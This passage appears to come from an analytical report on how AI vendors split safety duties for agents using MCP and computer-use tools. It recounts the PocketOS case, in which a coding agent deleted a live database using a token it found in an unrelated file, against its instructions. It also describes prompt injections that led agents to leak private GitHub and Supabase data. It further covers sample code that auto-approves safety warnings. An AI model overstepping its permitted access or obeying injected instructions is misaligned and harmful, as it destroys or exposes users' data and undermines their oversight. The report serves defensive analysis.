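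The host can't detect every answer from a replacement model by the marker alone. After a switch, Anthropic's API usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement for about an hour. No model has declined those requests, so they have no marker, and the host has to check the `model` field and usage record instead. If a refusal comes partway through a streamed answer, the opening message has already named the original model, so the host has to read the marker or the final usage record.

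When another model takes over in the middle of a streamed answer, it receives the text of the partial answer but not any tool calls the original model had already written. Anthropic tells developers to leave those calls out of the conversation when they send the next turn. If a host runs each call as soon as it arrives, it could delete a document before the switch, and the replacement model would have no record of the deletion.

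The feature's setting also doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so a helper agent may get a refusal where the main agent would have switched models. If the replacement model is overloaded, the caller gets the original refusal. Inspect supports the feature only through Anthropic's own API. If the company reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft Azure, Inspect ignores the setting and displays a warning.

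Inspect records the original model, the replacement and the number of switches, so a researcher can tell the two models' answers apart. UK AISI says that Anthropic doesn't report the category when a replacement answers, but Anthropic's current guide lists it as part of the marker. UK AISI may have written this before Anthropic added it.

Whether Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output also depends on the category. It charges for some of these refusals, including those in biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, but not for those in cybersecurity. It charges in the categories where it measures few false alarms, so a developer doing legitimate security work is less likely to pay for the classifier's mistakes.

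### Warnings in tools that operate a screen

Some agents operate a screen. The model receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as a click at a certain point, and the calling software carries it out. A "Delete" button on a web page has no MCP label marking it as destructive, so vendors have developed their own warnings.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A list of pending safety checks | A `safety_decision`, which may require confirmation | A classifier steers the model |
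| Who must respond | The calling software | The calling software | The model |
| Expected response | Return the ID of each check | Return a `safety_acknowledgement` | Check whether the instruction came from the user |

OpenAI attaches safety checks to a proposed action. Each check has an ID and may also have a type and a message, according to OpenAI's *Class ResponseComputerToolCallOutputItem.AcknowledgedSafetyCheck*. One type warns of malicious instructions. If the software continues without returning the IDs, the API rejects its next request with an error, as a developer reported in the forum thread *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*.

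Google classifies an action as allowed, blocked or requiring confirmation. For newer Gemini models, it has seven categories of risky action, including payments, sending messages, creating accounts and changing or deleting data. Developers can disable some of these categories, though the model may still ask for confirmation. A scan of screenshots for prompt injections is off unless the developer turns it on.

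Anthropic's injection scan is on by default, and a developer has to contact the company to turn it off. The scan's classifiers examine what the tool returns, such as a screenshot. If they flag a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user, according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*. In September 2025, Anthropic said the classifiers steered the model to ask the user for confirmation. Either way, this safeguard depends on the model following the guidance, whereas OpenAI and Google send a warning that ordinary code can act on.

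In Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's own browser product, one classifier checks incoming content and another checks every action before it runs. The product blocks a flagged action or pauses it for the user's approval. Anthropic can enforce the pause because it controls the host. When another company builds the host, that company's software carries out the clicks.

The vendors also differ on which actions need confirmation. Suppose a user asks an agent to log in to the document store's website and delete the old draft. Under OpenAI's guidance, the agent can log in without asking again, because the user requested it, but the software should ask just before the deletion. Google's suggested instructions for a model require confirmation before logging in to any account. They have no separate rule for deletion, but Google's built-in category for changes to data covers it. The same request could therefore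 lead to one confirmation question in an application built on OpenAI's guidance and two in one built on Google's.

### Who has to ask the user?

OpenAI and Google both require the calling software to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI tells developers to enforce this in the application and the environment where actions run, warning that "The model's request to act is not user permission." Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* is stricter about ignored warnings, because Google's terms of service forbid developers to bypass requests for human confirmation. Anthropic requires developers to explain the risks to users and get their consent before enabling computer use in a product, but that consent applies to computer use in general rather than to each action.

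Google assigns responsibility more broadly in some of its contracts. An April 2025 version of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* makes developers responsible for choosing suitable safety settings and forbids them from bypassing protective measures. Google Cloud's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service*, which covers a separate business product, makes the customer solely responsible for supervising agents and for everything the agents do.

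The technical checks are weaker than these rules. An API can require software to acknowledge a safety check, but the acknowledgement doesn't prove that anyone asked the user. Steel, a company that rents out browsers for agents, provides starter code in *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* that acknowledges every OpenAI safety check automatically. Steel tells developers to require a person's approval instead before using the code in a real product.

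Google has published code with a similar weakness. In its Gemini API guide, the sample function for handling a warning prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. A comment in the code gives "TERMINATE" as the alternative, and Google instructs developers in the guide to prompt the user. The corresponding Google Cloud function does wait for the user to type yes or no. If a developer copied the Gemini API function unchanged, their software would acknowledge every warning that requires confirmation without asking the user.

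Software can also lose a confirmation that the user gave. In *ComputerUseToolset*, anant-acog reported this problem with Google's own Agent Development Kit and a Gemini 2.5 model. The kit displayed a safety prompt and the user clicked "Yes", but the kit apparently didn't include the required acknowledgement in its next message. The Gemini API rejected the request and the task failed.

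## What has gone wrong when one vendor's safety assumptions met another vendor's tools?

Several companies have published accounts of AI agents that leaked or destroyed data while using another company's tools. The table lists three of these cases. It also includes a weakness that many products inherited from MCP's official software kits and, for contrast, a case in which one company supplied both the agent and the tools.

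| Case | Agent | Tools | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 in Claude Desktop | GitHub's MCP server | Researchers leaked private data from a test account |
| Supabase, July 2025 | Cursor | Supabase's MCP server | Researchers showed how private database records could leak |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor | Railway's API, without MCP | The agent deleted a company's live database |
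| MCP software kits, April 2026 | Many products | Servers started on the same machine | Researchers ran commands on six live platforms |
| Railway's own agent, around March 2026 | Railway's built-in agent | Railway | A customer reported losing a database and its disk |

### Private GitHub data in a public repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 26, 2025) describes a test of GitHub's official MCP server with a host and model from Anthropic. The test account had several private repositories (project folders) and a public one, which anyone on GitHub could read and comment on. When the user asked the agent to look through the public project's bug reports, a prompt injection in one of them led it to copy private data into the public repository. The leaked data included the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

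GitHub's access controls worked as designed. The user was entitled to read the private repositories and write to the public one, and the agent did both on the user's behalf. GitHub could reasonably expect the host to check whether the user wanted the two actions combined, since Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. But Invariant Labs said that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this as the researchers' suspicion, not a measurement, though the high approval rates that Anthropic later published for Claude Code make it plausible. With confirmation turned off, the model's training was the last safeguard, and it failed against a fairly simple injection.

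Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server, because the server's code had no flaw. It proposed using software between the host and the server to limit an agent to one repository per session. This limit would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop a developer from asking an agent to compare two projects. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such limits, so it had a commercial reason to look for the solution outside GitHub.

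GitHub did change its server that August, when it announced that the version it hosts would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access keys (GitHub, 2025). The scan is free and works with any vendor's agent. It probably wouldn't have prevented the leak in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like an access key.

### A support ticket and a Supabase database

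*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarizes a demonstration by the security company General Analysis. In it, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets, and a prompt injection in one ticket leads the agent to copy private records where the ticket's sender can read them.

Supabase lets developers set rules for which rows of a table each user may see. According to Willison, the agent's database access bypassed all of these rules. Supabase replied that MCP doesn't bypass them, but acknowledged that the server had higher privileges in this case. Both statements can be true. The rules still applied to ordinary accounts but didn't restrict the agent's account, so the private records in the example would have leaked either way.

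Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) shows what the company had expected others to do. Supabase relied partly on hosts, noting that most of them, including Cursor and Claude Code, ask for approval of each tool call. This was a fair description of those two products, but many open-source hosts have no approval step by default. The company also expected developers to keep agents away from live customer data, but it concedes that many people who build applications with AI have only one database and work directly on it.

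Supabase wrapped query results in a warning that told the model not to follow instructions inside them. It tested the warning on less capable models, which it considered easier to fool. MCP Security Bench found that stronger models were more vulnerable, so Supabase's tests may have understated the risk. Supabase concluded that its guardrails had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. No customer had reported a leak through MCP.

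Supabase's server now has a read-only mode, which blocks changes to the database. The documentation recommends it, but users still have to turn it on by adding a setting to the server's address. In the demonstration, read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing the private records back into the database, but not from reading them and sending them out through another company's tool. Supabase's more recent plan to ask users before running a query that deletes data wouldn't help either, because the leak doesn't involve deleting data.

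### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent was working on a routine task in a test environment. According to the company's founder (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request. The volume, which held the company's live database, was deleted in nine seconds.

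PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and assumed it could do nothing else, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway assumed that anyone with a valid token meant what they asked for. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out authenticated requests immediately. Cursor's safeguards included instructions telling the model not to take destructive actions unless the user asked, but the model deleted the volume anyway.

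When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it said it had guessed that only the test environment would be affected. A model's account of its own actions, written afterwards, is weak evidence of what caused them. But a person could also make that guess, since nothing in the request distinguished test data from live data.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data.

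The two companies still describe the token differently. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that this token could do far more than its job required, which matters most for safety.

Railway then made API deletions reversible for 48 hours, a change it announced on May 1 (Railway, 2026). Its website already offered this for manual deletions. So one mismatch in this case was within Railway itself, which treated a deletion on its website more cautiously than the same request from a program. The problem had also come up before. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked about a volume deleted on April 13, and a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window didn't cover the API.

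Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggested making the caller type the volume's name, but an agent could probably do that too, just as models supply the confirmation values that some MCP servers require. He also suggested approval by text message or email, which would involve a person more reliably but would interrupt every automated script that deletes a volume. The 48-hour delay avoids both problems and works with any vendor's model, as long as someone notices the deletion in time. It does not help with a leak, because nobody can take back data that a stranger has already read.

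The deletion did not involve MCP. The agent sent its request from a command line, so Cursor had no tool label to check and no MCP server could prompt the user. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server as a safer route, with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects the user selects. These limits would reduce the damage from many mistakes, but an agent that can also run shell commands may find a more powerful token elsewhere on the machine, as this one did.

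### A default in the official software kits

When an MCP server runs on the user's own machine, the host starts it by running a command from its configuration. MCP's official software kits run whatever command they receive. If a product lets outsiders influence that command, those outsiders can run their own programs on the product's machine.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published on April 15, 2026, describes this as a critical flaw in MCP's design. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms and found the weakness in well-known products such as LiteLLM and LangFlow. They estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. The figure of 150 million downloads is a much poorer guide to the risk, because one company may download the same kit thousands of times and many products never give outsiders access to the configuration.

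OX contacted Anthropic on January 7. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic replied that it believed "this design does represent a secure default." OX Security reports that Anthropic also considered developers responsible for checking any input before it reaches the command. OX wanted the kits to run only approved commands or servers described in a fixed manifest. It also proposed requiring developers to switch on a clearly marked "dangerous mode" before using changeable commands. Anthropic declined these proposals but updated its security documentation to advise caution.

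The other companies that OX contacted gave similar answers. LangChain said the application's author was responsible, and FastMCP, which makes a popular toolkit for servers, didn't consider the behavior a vulnerability. Cursor pointed out that its users have to accept configuration changes. Google called it a known issue in Gemini CLI and planned no near-term fix. flyingpenguin, whose author has built a rival product, takes the agreement as a sign of shallow thinking about security, but it could equally mean that engineers at all five companies understood the feature in the same way.

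Anthropic's position has a sound technical basis. This feature exists to start a program, and almost every programming language has a function that does the same. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it. The policy makes whoever deploys the server responsible for isolating it.

OX's better argument is that many teams independently made the same mistake, so a kit that made the mistake harder would have prevented a lot of harm. Kevin Curran, a cybersecurity professor at Ulster University quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, called the findings "a shocking gap" in basic AI infrastructure. One product, Flowise, filtered commands as Anthropic recommends, but OX got past the filter. This weakens Anthropic's claim that developers can handle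 the problem themselves. It also weakens OX's proposal to put a list of approved commands in the official kits, because Flowise's filter was such a list. A similar list in the kits might have failed in the same way, and for every product at once.

### Did crossing vendors cause the failures?

The GitHub leak could still have happened if a single company had built the host, the model and the tools, because it required only an agent that could read private data, read text from strangers and publish. Invariant Labs mentions that other researchers had recently found a vulnerability in GitLab Duo, an assistant that GitLab builds into its own platform.

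The Railway support thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* provides a closer comparison with PocketOS. In it, johanstivenrengifo describes asking Railway's built-in agent to analyze a connection error. The agent deleted the database, set up a new one and replaced the disk with an empty one, so the customer lost about 400 megabytes of backups of a production database. Railway had built both the agent and the tools it used. Abdelwahab says this agent presents all destructive operations for the user to review before they take effect. Either Railway added that step after the incident, or the customer approved a change without realizing what it would delete. The thread is one customer's account and doesn't include the outcome.

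Larger collections of incidents also make it hard to blame failures on combining one vendor's model with another's tools. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI. Many of these probably happened inside the companies that trained the models, where one company controls most of the system. The list can't show whether single-vendor or mixed-vendor systems fail more often, because METR selected the incidents it found interesting or well described, and nobody has counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

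None of these kinds of failure therefore required products from more than one vendor, but combining vendors did make some of them more likely. Supabase's server had no way to detect whether a host would ask the user before running a query, whereas a company that built both the server and the host could have made sure that it did. Vault stores passwords and encryption keys, and HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* states a similar limit. It excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model from the threats the server is meant to handle. The exclusion is understandable because HashiCorp has no control over which model its customers use, but it leaves them to find out whether the model's vendor or the host covers those threats.

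The boundary between vendors had a clearer effect on what happened afterwards. Crane held Cursor and Railway responsible and, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, blamed the systems around the model more than the model's decision. Railway emphasized that the agent had misread its task and that the token had broad access, but admitted that the API should have had an undo. The customer of Railway's built-in agent had only one company to ask. In the software-kit case, OX took its request to Anthropic even though, as Tom's Hardware reports, MCP had belonged to a foundation since December 2025.

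Fixes came fastest where one company could make them alone. Railway changed its API within about a week of the PocketOS deletion. GitHub took almost three months to add a scan that covers only part of the problem. The default in the software kits was still in place when OX published its advisory.

### Do common components make failures coincide?

The software-kit case is an example of a more general worry called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The worry is familiar from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 paper *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* showed that harm can occur even without such a shock. If employers all screen job applicants with the same algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's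 own method. When it underrates a good applicant, every employer makes the same mistake, and no independent second opinion corrects it.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea from whole systems to shared parts, such as datasets and models. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same parts will tend to produce the same outcomes for the same people. This is closer to the case of MCP, because vendors share the protocol and its software kits but use different models. The comparison is still loose, since a software kit passes messages and starts programs but doesn't make decisions about people.

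When companies share code, serious flaws occur in fewer years but affect more products at once. Suppose ten products each have a 10% chance per year of a serious flaw in the code that starts local servers. If each company writes its own code and the flaws are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one product has a flaw in a given year, but only a one in ten billion chance that all ten do. If all ten use the same code, there is a 10% chance that all of them have the flaw and a 90% chance that none does. The average number of flawed products is one per year in both cases.

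The kits fit this pattern in one respect, because they follow the same design even though their code is separate. flyingpenguin reports that all ten official kits, each for a different programming language, had the default. The US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI services, so a flaw in that shared design can reach much of the industry.

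The outcomes varied more than the shared design suggests. OX named Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but only in Windsurf could an attack succeed without any action by the user. The hosts had inherited the same weakness but had different safeguards against it. The kits also differ in which optional parts of the protocol they implement. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) found that the TypeScript kit sends a certain optional notification and the Python kit does not. Flaws in those parts are less likely to affect every product at once, but a fix in one kit may not help the others.

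Products can also fail in the same way without sharing any code. OX tried to list a malicious test server in 11 directories of MCP servers and succeeded in nine. The directories have different operators, so a shared component probably doesn't explain the result. Most of the operators probably did little checking before listing a server, and each may have expected users or hosts to be careful.

### Does one shared fix reach everyone?

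The usual reply to the monoculture argument is that a shared component needs to be fixed only once. OX made this argument itself, claiming that a change to the official kits would instantly protect every product built on them, though each product's developers would still have to install the new version and release an update. Even so, changing the kits would have been much quicker than contacting projects individually, as OX did with more than 30 separate disclosures. Only three of the ten products in OX's advisory had a patch when it was published.

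When someone reports a flaw in one MCP kit, its maintainers check whether the other kits have the same flaw and try to release all the fixes together, so that no kit stays exposed after the flaw becomes public. This procedure starts only if the maintainers agree that there is a flaw. In this case they considered the behavior intentional, so no common fix followed.

The protocol's July 2026 revision is a better test of the reply, because this time the maintainers changed something for everyone. The table draws on *The New MCP Specification* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri), an analysis by the security company Akamai, and *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026).

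| Change | What improves for everyone | What a developer now has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol no longer has sessions | Attackers have no session identifier to steal | Servers must check any saved state that a host sends back |
| Servers can ask questions only in reply to a request | Servers can't interrupt users unprompted | Little extra |
| Stricter login rules | Login codes are harder to misuse | Hosts must check which service issued each code |
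| Servers can supply interactive panels | Hosts can review a panel's design in advance | Hosts must isolate panels, and servers must clean the content they show |
| Long-running tasks become an official extension | Slow jobs can continue in the background | Servers must limit resources and tie each task to its owner |

The first change removed protocol sessions. Under the old rules, a server gave the host a session identifier, and anyone who stole it could pose as the user. This can't happen to any product that has moved to the new version, and individual developers get that protection without devising their own defense. To that extent, a shared fix does what its supporters promise.

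Many servers still have to remember something between calls. Suppose the document store needs to know which draft a user has open. Model Context Protocol advises the store's developer to return a "handle", a short piece of text that identifies the draft, for the model to include in its next call. The maintainers found that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can read the handle and use it with several tools. But the handle is then part of the conversation, where other tools and injected text may be able to reach it. The server therefore has to check that the account presenting the handle owns the draft. Otherwise, one customer's agent could delete another customer's work.

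According to Zavodchik and colleagues, the specification includes a warning to verify such data but doesn't give a method, so each server's developer has to design one. In terms of the earlier calculation, the revision replaced one shared risk with many separate ones. A single mistake is now less likely to expose the whole industry at once, but developers could make one in any of thousands of servers. Akamai sells protection for such servers and benefits from drawing attention to the danger. SecurityWeek adds that the new exposure is in the servers people build on the protocol, not in the protocol itself.

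Hosts now also display the panels in the fourth row, which are small web pages that a server supplies, such as a form with a "Delete" button. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires actions that start in a panel to go through the same consent process as an ordinary tool call. This common rule is useful, but each host decides how its consent process works. If a host runs destructive calls without asking, the panel's button will also delete the draft without asking. MCP has a security group that reviews threats to the protocol, but Model Context Protocol leaves guides for securing individual hosts to the companies that make those hosts.

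Even the improvements in the middle column apply only to products that adopt them. For example, hosts must now verify which service issued a login code, but that service is only advised to include its name. The new check therefore depends on a company that may have no connection with MCP.

The four main software kits, which developers download almost half a billion times a month, supported the revision on the day of its release. That same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support was coming to the Claude products. But an older server doesn't change until its developer updates it. The old method for registering hosts with a login service also has the twelve-month retirement period, so it will coexist with its replacement until at least July 2027.

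MCP had no login rules when it was released, and the July revision was the fourth to change them. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, expects that servers from the first year still rely on assumptions the protocol has abandoned, though there is no count of these servers. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft and the NSA both recommend putting a common gateway in front of all of a company's servers to check identities and record every call. The company can then apply one fix to old and new servers together. This only works if every agent goes through the gateway, though, and an agent might bypass it with a stray token like the one from a forgotten file that the PocketOS agent used to reach Railway.
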